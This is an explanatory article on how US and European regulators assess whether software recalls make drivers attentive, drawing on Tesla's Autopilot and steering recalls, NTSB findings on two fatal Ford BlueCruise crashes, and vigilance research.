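# How safety regulators verify that software fixes keep operators attentive

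## Why attention is hard to verify after a software fix

Carmakers can correct some safety problems by sending new software to a car wirelessly, without a workshop visit. Most of these over-the-air updates change only how the car works, but a few are meant to change how the driver behaves. For instance, the new software may warn a driver who has stopped watching the road and, if the warning fails, turn off the function that tempted the driver to look away. Regulators know how to check whether a new part fixes a fault. Checking whether new software makes drivers pay attention is a different task, and recall procedures were developed around parts.

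The difficulty arises mainly with partial driving automation, which is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale maintained by the engineering association SAE International. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. An update to such a car may have a behavioural target, which is a result it must produce in what people do, such as drivers watching the road. Other targets, such as keeping the steering motor working, concern only the machine.

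### Recalls, remedies and approval

In the United States, no agency approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards if something looks wrong. A recall follows either from a breach of one of those standards or from a defect in a component's design, manufacture or performance that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA applies the same defect test to software as to brakes or wiring. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify the agency, owners and dealers and correct the problem at no charge. NHTSA is responsible for monitoring this correction, known as the remedy.

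NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists four kinds of inquiry: a defect petition, a preliminary evaluation, an engineering analysis and a recall query. A preliminary evaluation looks at early signs of a defect, and the agency can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which goes deeper. A recall query examines whether the remedy or scope of an earlier recall was adequate. The Office of Defects Investigation has a small staff, a little over 90 people by NHTSA's count, and the agency administered nearly 900 recalls in 2020.

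NHTSA also has limited power over the remedy. It usually defers to the manufacturer's choice of repair and must hold a hearing before imposing a different one, according to *Part III Navigating NHTSA*, a guide for the car industry by the law firm Honigman. Some safety updates are also made without a recall. For example, NHTSA counted 97 crashes, none with injuries, in its investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets a user move a car through a parking lot with a phone. The agency closed the investigation because of over-the-air updates.

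European regulators do their main check before a model goes on sale. Under type approval, a manufacturer must show a national authority that the model meets the applicable regulations, usually through tests by a laboratory that the authority has designated. An update that alters an approved property can require an extension of the approval. Authorities also check cars already on the road and can order recalls, but their evidence comes mainly from tests done before ordinary owners have used the system, while NHTSA relies mainly on later complaints and crashes.

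### A fix that needs nothing from the driver

Tesla's 2025 power-steering recall is an example of a fix aimed at a machine rather than at a driver's attention. On some 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars, excess voltage could overstress parts of a circuit board in the steering system and cause a loss of power assistance. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2023 after 12 owners complained. By February 2024, when the agency moved to an engineering analysis, there were 2,388 complaints, one associated crash and more than 50 cars that had allegedly needed a tow, according to NHTSA's *Loss of steering control* (2024).

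Tesla released software that prevents the voltage breakdown. Cars began to receive it in October 2023, and 99% of the affected US vehicles had it by January 2025, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025). That filing made the matter a recall, after most of the cars had already been repaired. Tesla had acted after a regulator outside the United States pressed it on the issue, and it denied any link with the American inquiry in its *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004*.

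Tesla maintained that its design allows a loss of steering assistance only once the car has stopped. Yet about two-thirds of the complaints that gave a speed reported the problem at 5 mph or more, and one owner reported a wheel that would not turn at 75 mph. Some of these cars may have lost assistance at a standstill and then driven off without it. But engineers have ways to settle this kind of dispute. NHTSA recovered the steering rack from the crashed car, and a laboratory could put the same voltage through the same board under the old software and the new.

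NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on June 25, 2026, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). It did so in view of the recall, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs*. Whether the repair was adequate never depended on how owners drove.

Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023 for about two million cars with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, because the system's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA opened a recall query four months later. Honigman says a usual trigger for a recall query is a complaint from an owner whose car's fault has come back after the repair. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened the query, lists 20 crashes in its summary table. None came from an owner's complaint, and most came from crash reports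 that companies must file under a standing federal order. An owner notices a fault like heavy steering and reports it, but a driver whose mind has wandered may not notice and has little reason to report it.

### Four links between an update and fewer crashes

A software fix meant to change how drivers behave works only if four things happen: the update is installed and active in the car, the software behaves differently as a result, drivers then behave differently, and fewer crashes follow. Each step needs its own evidence, and a regulator can easily mistake good evidence of one step for evidence of the next.

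Installation is the easiest to count, because manufacturers report it every quarter. By January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in the Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows a similar rate for the steering recall, with 375,713 of 376,241 cars remedied, or 99.9%. A vehicle counts as "remedied" if the manufacturer has repaired it, inspected it and found no need for repair, or returned it to inventory, regardless of what the driver does. Tesla's first report on the Autopilot recall, dated May 1, 2024, showed that nearly 90% of the cars already had the remedy. Six days earlier, NHTSA had opened its query, citing crashes after the remedy and preliminary results from its own tests of updated vehicles.

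An installed update may also be partly switched off. Tesla told the agency that one portion of the Autopilot remedy requires the owner to opt in and that a driver can readily reverse it. Regulators cannot tell from a count of completed updates whether that portion is on, but they could tell from a log of each car's settings. Drivers who opt in to stricter supervision are also probably not typical. Many of them may have been watching the road already, so comparing them with drivers who did not opt in could make the fix look more effective than it is.

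Testers can establish on a closed track whether the software behaves differently. They take their hands off the wheel or look away, time the warnings, and repeat the trial with the old version. They might find that the first warning now comes after 10 seconds instead of 30. That difference is repeatable, but it doesn't show how owners respond to the warning. An owner might look up and keep looking up, or might tug the wheel and go back to a phone.

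Nobody can observe attention directly, so researchers and regulators measure proxies for it, such as force on the steering wheel, the direction of the driver's gaze, a button press, or the time taken to brake. Every proxy can give a misleading result. A hand resting on the wheel produces force whether or not the driver is thinking about traffic, and a driver can face the road and fail to register a stopped truck. Gaze is generally a better proxy than steering force, but it shows only where the eyes point, not what the driver has understood.

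An evaluation can also be circular if it measures only the behavior that the fix enforces. If an update requires drivers to apply force to the wheel more often, they will do so because the system otherwise cuts out. Data on steering force would then show a large improvement even if drivers had learned only to trigger the sensor. To find out whether drivers are more attentive, an evaluator needs a measure that the fix does not enforce, such as how quickly drivers respond to a hazard that the car has missed.

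Crash logs record how drivers behave under real conditions, with no experimenter present. In its earlier Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 135 incidents and found that in 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. But the sample contains only crashes and leaves out drivers who saw the hazard in time and braked. The figure therefore cannot give the share of all drivers who were inattentive, or show by itself whether that share fell after an update.

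Crashes are the outcome people care about most, but they are also the hardest to interpret because serious ones are rare relative to the distance people drive. Suppose a fleet averages 20 relevant crashes a year. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the annual count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 4.5. A fix that prevented a fifth of the crashes would lower the expected count to 16, but a drop of four could easily happen by chance from one year to the next. The count can also change as the fleet grows, owners use the system on different roads, and further updates arrive.

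A fall in crashes after a software update does not establish that drivers became more attentive, because the update may also have made the car better at braking for obstacles. Drivers may also watch the road more and still crash as often if the remaining hazards leave them too little time to act. This uncertainty matters a good deal to a regulator who must decide whether a particular remedy fixed a particular defect, though it might matter little to one concerned only with harm.

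### What long watching does to people

Even a sound proxy measures attention at only one moment, and attention changes over the course of a task. The classic evidence comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed targets late in their shifts. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his experiments. Each person sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face, watching a pointer that moved one small step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped a double step, and the observer had to press a key.

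The double steps were easy to see for anyone looking for them, but observers missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate then rose slowly to around 28%. The ability to detect rare events declines with time on watch, and much of the decline comes early. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that observers' performance held up far better when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it.

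Level 2 automation makes driving somewhat more like Mackworth's task of watching a clock face, because it takes over the steering and speed control that otherwise keep a driver engaged and leaves the watching. The comparison is imperfect, since drivers have more to look at and their own safety to think about. Mackworth's result also bears on how long a trial should last. His observers did best in the first ten minutes, so a regulator who tests an updated car with volunteers for only ten minutes doesn't learn whether their attention declines later.

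A second problem with automation is that people check a machine less when it usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured this automation complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Across two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple computer flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

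For some participants, the routine corrected a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those with the constant one. The gap opened after about 20 minutes, so participants seem to have needed some experience of steady automation before they stopped checking it. In the second experiment, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants detected the failures very well with either routine.

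That last result suggests that a fix is hard to test realistically. A volunteer in a test car, with an observer in the back seat and no messages to answer, is close to the condition in which complacency did not appear, while an owner on a familiar commute with a phone in reach is closer to the one in which it did. The percentages do not carry over to real cars, because failures in the simulation were far more frequent than those of a modern driver-assistance system, but the concern is that the direction of the effect does. If one update adds stricter warnings and also makes the steering smoother and more dependable, the warnings push drivers to check the road while the better steering gives them less reason to. A test of the warnings alone would miss the effect of the steering.

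## How monitoring software decides that a driver is attentive

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer from steering force, gaze or head position whether a driver is attentive. The software sorts each sensor reading into a category such as "hands on wheel" or "eyes on road". A timer counts how long the driver has been in the wrong category, and the car issues a warning when the count reaches a limit. The warnings grow stronger if the driver does not respond, and the timer returns to zero once the driver does. A poor design choice at any of these steps can leave an inattentive driver without a warning.

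Ford's BlueCruise, for example, is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 led federal investigators to examine its settings closely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers one crash in San Antonio, Texas, and one in Philadelphia. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph.

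### From steering force to gaze zones

The simplest sensor measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. People who hold a wheel usually turn it a little, so the software treats small forces as a sign that hands are on it. But the sensor detects force rather than touch, so a driver with a light grip on a straight road may get a warning while watching carefully. A weight hung on one side of the wheel can also produce force when nobody is holding it.

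In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first visual warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input. In hands-free mode, the driver has to apply torque to the wheel only to start the system. On the San Antonio trip, the driver received two warnings to put his hands on the wheel, both more than five minutes before the crash, and the sensor detected force within 2 seconds of each. Judged by those readings alone, he would have seemed responsive. In 2020 the NTSB repeated a recommendation that six carmakers relying on torque alone find a better method.

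A camera measures something closer to attention. The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument cluster behind the wheel, the central touchscreen, a front side window or a footwell. Only looking through the windshield counts as attentive. This division is crude, because it classes a driver who checks the next lane through the side window as inattentive and one who stares at a billboard through the windshield as attentive.

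The direction is also an estimate, and in the Mach-E it can be off by as much as 4.1 degrees. The lower edge of the windshield zone is about 36 inches from the driver's eyes, where that error comes to 36 × tan 4.1°, or about 2.6 inches. The software could therefore assign a glance near the border between the windshield and the instruments to either zone.

### Drowsy and absent-minded drivers

The Mach-E's camera system monitors distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. Ford has a separate feature that checks variations in steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering. This limits its use in Level 2 driving, when the car does the steering.

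Other systems look for drowsiness in the eyelids, usually by measuring PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure), the share of time in which the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil. The measurement commonly spans a minute or more, which keeps ordinary blinks from setting off warnings but makes it slow to respond. A 3-second closure adds only 5 percentage points over a minute, while a car at 75 mph travels 330 feet in those 3 seconds. PERCLOS also misses a wide-awake driver who is reading a phone, and sunglasses can hide the eyelids from some cameras.

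A measure of eyelid closure needs many frames because a blink or a downward glance can look like sleep in a single image. In the San Antonio crash, the camera saved one still 2 seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. According to the gaze data, he was in the middle of a glance at the touchscreen at that moment, and eyelids drop when people look down. He could also have been blinking. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

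None of these sensors can reliably detect a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking of something else. The NTSB distinguishes this unintentional disengagement from deliberate misuse, such as texting. In some earlier crashes, it inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. That evidence comes too late for software that must warn the driver before a crash.

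### Timer, warnings, reset and lockout

BlueCruise's software treats a driver as distracted after they look away from the road ahead for 5 continuous seconds. It then starts a timed sequence called the alert escalation. A driver looking at the instrument cluster gets a visual warning there, then a chime 3 seconds later if they still have not looked up. A driver looking anywhere else off the road gets both at once. If neither works, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop, depending on whether the lane lines are visible.

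The driver can end the sequence by looking at the road. The 5-second timer resets whenever the camera detects a forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds. If a driver repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 seconds, the timer would never reach 5 seconds, even though the driver's eyes would be off the road 96% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet during each look away. Ford told the NTSB that after a warning, a driver who was looking far from the road, such as at the floor, must look at the road for longer, but that such cases are atypical.

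A lockout can catch a driver who keeps clearing warnings this way, because it counts instances of inattention and the count survives the reset. After repeated instances, the driver temporarily loses access to the automated function. The lockout's effect depends on what the designers count as one instance. If only a run through the whole escalation counts, a driver who looks up at every first chime never reaches the limit. If every first chime counts, a careful driver may lose the system after a few long looks at a map. The San Antonio driver received two distraction warnings in the last half minute, both the first chime in the sequence, so the stricter design would have counted two instances and the looser one none.

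### The last five seconds in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, the Mach-E was in the center lane of Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Mach-E's speed. Another driver had already seen the Honda and changed lanes. Neither the Mach-E's driver nor the car itself braked or steered away. The Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

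The monitoring module stored gaze data for the final 5 seconds. The third column of the table shows the reading of a timer that, like Ford's, resets every time the driver glances at the road. The last column shows the total time the driver spent looking away from the road.

| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Resetting timer at the end | Total time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console, 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
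| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console, 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console, 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver spent 80% of this time looking at the console, yet the timer never got close to 5 seconds. His first glance may have begun before the recording did, so it lasted at least 1.4 seconds, but the car issued no warning during the period. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each console glance was also shorter than the 2-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices, but he looked at the road too little between glances.

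The NTSB gives inconsistent figures for those three road glances. Its factual account puts their combined maximum at 0.4 seconds, while its analysis lists 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of 1 second. The analysis is more plausible because the glances add up to the full 5 seconds only with its figures. The timer would not have triggered an alert in either case.

The camera can detect a forward gaze in a 0.2-second glance, but a driver probably can't notice in that time that a car ahead has stopped. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people who briefly viewed driving scenes could detect sudden hazards in less than half a second when half the scenes contained one. When only 1% did, people missed the hazard in 57% of trials. A stopped car on a nearly empty highway at night is much closer to the second case. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens found that people who had looked inside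 the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking up. The San Antonio driver never looked at the road for that long in the final 5 seconds.

### The same drive under a cumulative rule

A different kind of timer adds up short looks away. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, expects monitoring systems to detect a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. Under this rule, the 4 seconds in the table could have triggered a warning only if earlier looks away also counted.

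Data that the car sent to Ford show at least two distraction warnings, one 29 seconds and one 8 seconds before impact. Each included a chime, so the driver had already been looking away for 5 seconds, or for 8 if he had been looking at the instrument cluster. The NTSB counted both periods and the final 4 seconds before impact, and estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. By that estimate he exceeded the 10-second limit by at least 4 seconds, so the rule would have produced a warning unless a 2-second glance at the road had reset the count.

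But the NTSB's sum seems to include some time outside the 30 seconds. A warning comes after the look away that triggers it, so the look that triggered the first warning took place mostly between 34 and 29 seconds before impact, or between 37 and 29. Only about 1 second of it falls within the 30 seconds, which reduces the total to between 10 and 13 seconds. The total still reaches the limit, but only just at the low end. The driver may also have looked away at other times that the car did not record.

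The rule can apply to any 30-second stretch, so the first long look still affects when a warning would have come. If the driver never looked at the road for 2 uninterrupted seconds, the two long looks alone would have brought the count to 10 seconds at some point between 14 and 8 seconds before impact. At the late end of that range, the warning would have come when he got his second warning anyway, and the cumulative rule would have differed mainly in then requiring him to watch the road for 2 full seconds while the Honda was in view.

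Nobody knows whether the driver looked at the road for 2 seconds at some point. The camera module kept only the last 5 seconds, and the NTSB could not determine whether he had been glancing the same way before that. He had time for a 2-second look between the two warnings, and again in the 3 seconds after the second one.

If he looked at the road for 2 seconds between the warnings but not after them, the count would have restarted from zero. If his second long look away from the road then lasted 8 seconds, the recorded glances would have brought the total to 10 seconds about 2.6 seconds before impact, which is little more than the time distracted people needed to react in the simulator. If it lasted 5 seconds, the total would have reached only 9 seconds. If he looked at the road for 2 seconds after the second warning, the cumulative rule, like Ford's timer, would have produced no warning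 in the final 5 seconds.

Ford's timer allows a driver to glance back and forth almost indefinitely, so the case for a cumulative rule does not depend on this one crash. But the crash data can't establish that the rule would have saved the Honda's driver, because the man in the Mach-E had already received two warnings within 21 seconds and was soon looking at the console again after the second.

### A phone in the line of sight

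The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Mach-E traveling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota ahead. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The Mach-E had warned its driver to look at the road 26 seconds before impact, and 3 seconds later the system registered her eyes as back on the road. For the final 5 seconds, the software placed her gaze in the windshield zone and classed her as attentive, with high confidence.

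The camera's still image showed the driver's left hand holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators suspected it was a phone, so they tested how the software would classify a driver looking at a phone in that position. In November 2024, they sat a volunteer in a parked 2022 Mach-E at a Ford facility in Michigan and matched his position to the image. Ford set the monitoring system to run as if BlueCruise were on, and investigators watched its classifications live.

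The volunteer looked at a series of points without a phone, then with one held horizontally and vertically. The software classed his gaze as on the windshield when he looked at the phone in either position, but as on the instruments when he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there. The phone was 6 inches long, so it presumably raised the point he was looking at into the windshield zone. The software estimates the direction of a driver's gaze but not the distance to what the driver is looking at, and the camera cannot capture an object held between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

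The software classified most of the other points correctly, treating looks at markers on the windshield as forward and looks at markers just below it as off the road. The one exception was a marker on the left below the windshield. When the phone was horizontal, the volunteer had to move his head a good deal to see this marker, and the classification switched back and forth between the two zones. Investigators had placed the markers 2.6 to 3.0 inches from the border to allow for the 4.1-degree gaze error, so the results show little about how the software performs right at the border.

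This small examination used one volunteer, one phone and 15 combinations of phone position and gaze target. The car was stationary, and the volunteer was 3 inches taller than the woman whose position he copied. One clear case is enough to establish that the error can happen, but the results don't show how often it happens among ordinary drivers on real roads. To estimate that rate, a regulator would need to test people of different heights, with and without glasses, by day and by night, with many repeated looks from each person.

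The examination also did not establish what the Philadelphia driver was looking at. The NTSB could not examine her phone. Phone records showed no call or text at the time of the crash, but those records would not have shown her use of other apps. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, above the legal limit of 0.08. A drunk driver staring at the road and a sober driver reading a phone above the wheel could have produced the same gaze reading.

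She also had less time to react than the San Antonio driver. At her speed, the road allowed a clear view for about 5 seconds at most, and a car that swerved out of the lane ahead of her probably shortened that. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver at the posted speed limit would likely have had time to respond. The case is good evidence of a gap in the monitoring, but weaker evidence that closing it would have prevented the crash.

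### Ford's reply and the recommendations

Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is consistent with the NTSB's main criticism, which was of the design. As far as the data show, the timer in San Antonio worked as Ford had designed it. A regulator who tested only whether the software met Ford's own specification would probably have passed it.

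Ford also told WardsAuto that alcohol impairment was a key factor in the crashes. That was true in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the impaired driver was in the stationary Honda, and police saw no sign of intoxication in the Mach-E's driver. Alcohol may help explain why the Honda was stopped in the lane, but not why the Mach-E's driver failed to see it.

In recommendations H-26-4 to NHTSA and H-26-5 to Ford, the NTSB asked for much the same changes to driver monitoring systems. The systems should warn drivers about short looks away that add up over a prolonged period. They should distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in the same line of sight, such as a phone. They should also time the first and later warnings to minimize how long drivers' eyes are off the road. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require these changes in every new passenger vehicle capable of Level 2 driving.

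Neither recommendation gives a number of seconds for any of the three. NHTSA would have to choose the limits and the length of the reset before anyone could test a car against them. It would also have to weigh failing to catch distracted drivers against false alarms, since a stricter timer will warn more drivers who are only checking the next lane.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", WardsAuto reported. The NTSB had first asked NHTSA to work on performance standards for driver monitoring in 2020. In July 2025, before the new recommendations, NHTSA told the NTSB that it was still researching driver monitoring and had the expertise to develop such standards on its own. It is unclear whether NHTSA or Ford has formally answered the new recommendations. Both recommendations concern only new vehicles, so even full acceptance would not oblige Ford to change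 the timer in cars already on the road.

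## The Tesla Autopilot recall and the inquiry into its remedy

Unlike Ford, Tesla has already changed driver monitoring across a whole fleet on the road. It filed the recall in December 2023, after NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

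NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. By June 2022 it had studied 16 crashes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. The agency then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22002) and looked at Autopilot crashes of every kind.

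### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, all from before September 2023. They analyzed 446 of them in detail using onboard video, data recorders and logs. For the other 510, which came in between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

They set aside 489 crashes, about half. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of these, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The evidence was too thin in 131, and 81 were unrelated to the inquiry or happened without Autopilot fully on. A further 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system that also steers on city streets, and 37 fell under "other". The remaining 467 formed three groups:

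- In 211 frontal crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path.
- In 145 low-traction crashes, the car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111 override crashes, the driver apparently turned Autosteer off by moving the wheel and didn't notice, while cruise control stayed on.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal, and they killed 14 people.

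For the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, investigators worked out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, for 5 to 10 seconds in 40, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and for less than 2 seconds in 8. So in 59 crashes (54%), the driver had at least 5 seconds to react, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 510 feet. Few drivers used that time. Besides the late braking already described, 78% of drivers either did not steer away or did so less than a second before impact.

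One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

This method depends on the road and the hazard, so investigators do not have to guess where the driver was looking. But a driver can see a truck well before realizing that it is blocking the lane, so the time available to act may be shorter than the time the hazard was in view. NHTSA also gave no matching figures for drivers who crashed with Autopilot off, and some of them surely hit things they had time to see as well. The visibility times are good evidence that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes or made them less severe, but weaker evidence that Autopilot made drivers less attentive.

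NHTSA's case against the design rests more on two other findings. The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's monitoring criteria, so the software had classified them as engaged. Tesla was also an outlier among the makers of Level 2 systems that NHTSA compared, because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that was easy to turn on and took a large share of control. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, attributes "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes" to this mismatch.

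Autopilot's steering illustrates the mismatch. When a driver tried to adjust the car's course by hand, the wheel resisted, and enough force switched Autosteer off. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centering. Tesla's design could therefore discourage drivers from staying involved in the steering and leave them thinking that the car was still steering when it wasn't. Of the 55 crashes involving an override that investigators analyzed in detail, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the driver's input cancelled Autosteer.

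### The five parts of the remedy

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023. Tesla decided on December 5 to issue a recall and filed it a week later. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company said it was acting "in the interest of resolving EA22-002" while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". It accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but stressed that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla's notice to customers, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, calls the recall voluntary.

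NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla the following May, describes the remedy's five parts. The last column of the table gives the behavior each part was evidently meant to produce.

| Problem | Change in the software | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realize that Autosteer has gone off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull; if the driver's steering then cancels Autosteer, cruise control goes off too and the car slows | Drivers notice that they have to steer and take over at once |
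| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attentiveness requirements as the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights | Drivers watch the road ahead at junctions |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring in the moments after activation | Drivers keep watching once the car takes over the steering |
| Drivers disengage during the trip | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns | Drivers stay attentive to avoid losing Autopilot |
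| Drivers overlook alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the center screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) | Drivers notice a warning sooner and respond |

The second part still lets a driver who passes the stricter checks use Autopilot off the highway, even though Tesla intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways unless it is working with the city-streets feature. Tesla chose to ask for more attention on those roads instead of blocking the function there, so the success of this part depends entirely on the driver.

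The suspension, a lockout in the sense used earlier, comes only after repeated strikes. A driver gets a strike after an alert escalation or frequent warnings, and three strikes cause a forced shutdown, which Tesla calls a strikeout. The one-week suspension follows three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available. By that description, a driver needs at least 9 or 15 strikes to lose Autopilot for a week, and NHTSA noted that a strike may require other conditions. This spares careful drivers who get an occasional warning, but it also lets persistently inattentive drivers accumulate many strikes before they are suspended.

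None of the five parts changes how the car behaves on a slippery road, although 31% of the 467 crashes involved low traction. In those crashes, the car generally left its lane almost as soon as lane centering failed, so even an attentive driver might not have had time to recover. Better attention could help mainly by leading drivers to turn Autopilot off before the road became slippery. Tesla addressed loss of traction in a separate update outside the recall.

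NHTSA and Tesla also seem to have had different ideas of success. NHTSA complained that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention", while Tesla wrote that the new controls would "further encourage" drivers to meet their responsibility. A louder or larger warning counts as encouragement even if many drivers ignore it. NHTSA's wording sets a higher standard, but the agency never stated what share of drivers had to be attentive, or for how much of the time. NHTSA and Tesla could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the remedy was adequate.

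### Evidence that opened the recall query

NHTSA closed EA22002 on April 25, 2024, and opened recall query RQ24009 the same day. The agency had three main pieces of evidence that the remedy might be inadequate, each about a different step between releasing an update and reducing crashes.

Of the 20 crashes in cars with the remedy, 9 were frontal, 6 were low-traction and 5 were override crashes. NHTSA listed no injuries in any of them. The crashes show that all three types could still happen after the update, but not how many crashes the update had prevented, because NHTSA published no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate and 20 crashes is a small sample for estimating one.

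The mix of crashes barely changed after the recall. Frontal, low-traction and override crashes made up 45%, 30% and 25% of the 20 crashes after the recall, compared with 45%, 31% and 24% of the 467 before it. If the remedy had made drivers more attentive without improving grip, the frontal share should have fallen relative to the low-traction share. The similar mix hints that the remedy did not make drivers more attentive, but with so few crashes the match could easily be chance.

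The nine frontal crashes provide the most direct evidence about whether drivers were paying attention, but NHTSA has not published how long the hazard was visible or when the car last warned the driver. The low-traction crashes provide little evidence about attention. The override crashes are hard to interpret without knowing whether the single-pull setting was on in those cars, because that part of the remedy did not operate with the setting off.

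The agency's second piece of evidence came from its Vehicle Research and Test Center, which compared the old software with the new. With the cabin camera obscured, testers could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the update did not make the first warning come earlier when the camera could not see the driver. This can happen on the road, because a driver can cover the camera and some of the recalled cars may not have one. In cars without a camera, any improvement would have to come from steering input or some other signal.

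But the result applies only to that condition. It does not show whether the remedy changed when the warnings began if the camera had a clear view, or whether it changed the later warnings and the suspension. NHTSA called the testing preliminary, and its letter does not give the number of trials, the speeds or the precision of the timing. It is also unclear whether testers tried the situations in which the remedy was supposed to be strictest, just after activation and near traffic lights. If they ran only a few trials on an open road, they would not have tested those changes.

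The third concern was the single-pull setting, the opt-in part of the remedy. Owners who received the update over the air have to find the setting in a menu, and the test center was able to change it while driving. Tesla tells its service centers to start the recall repair by checking the car's software version, but a car may have the right version with the setting on or off. NHTSA's finding does not include how many owners turned the setting on or how well it works for them.

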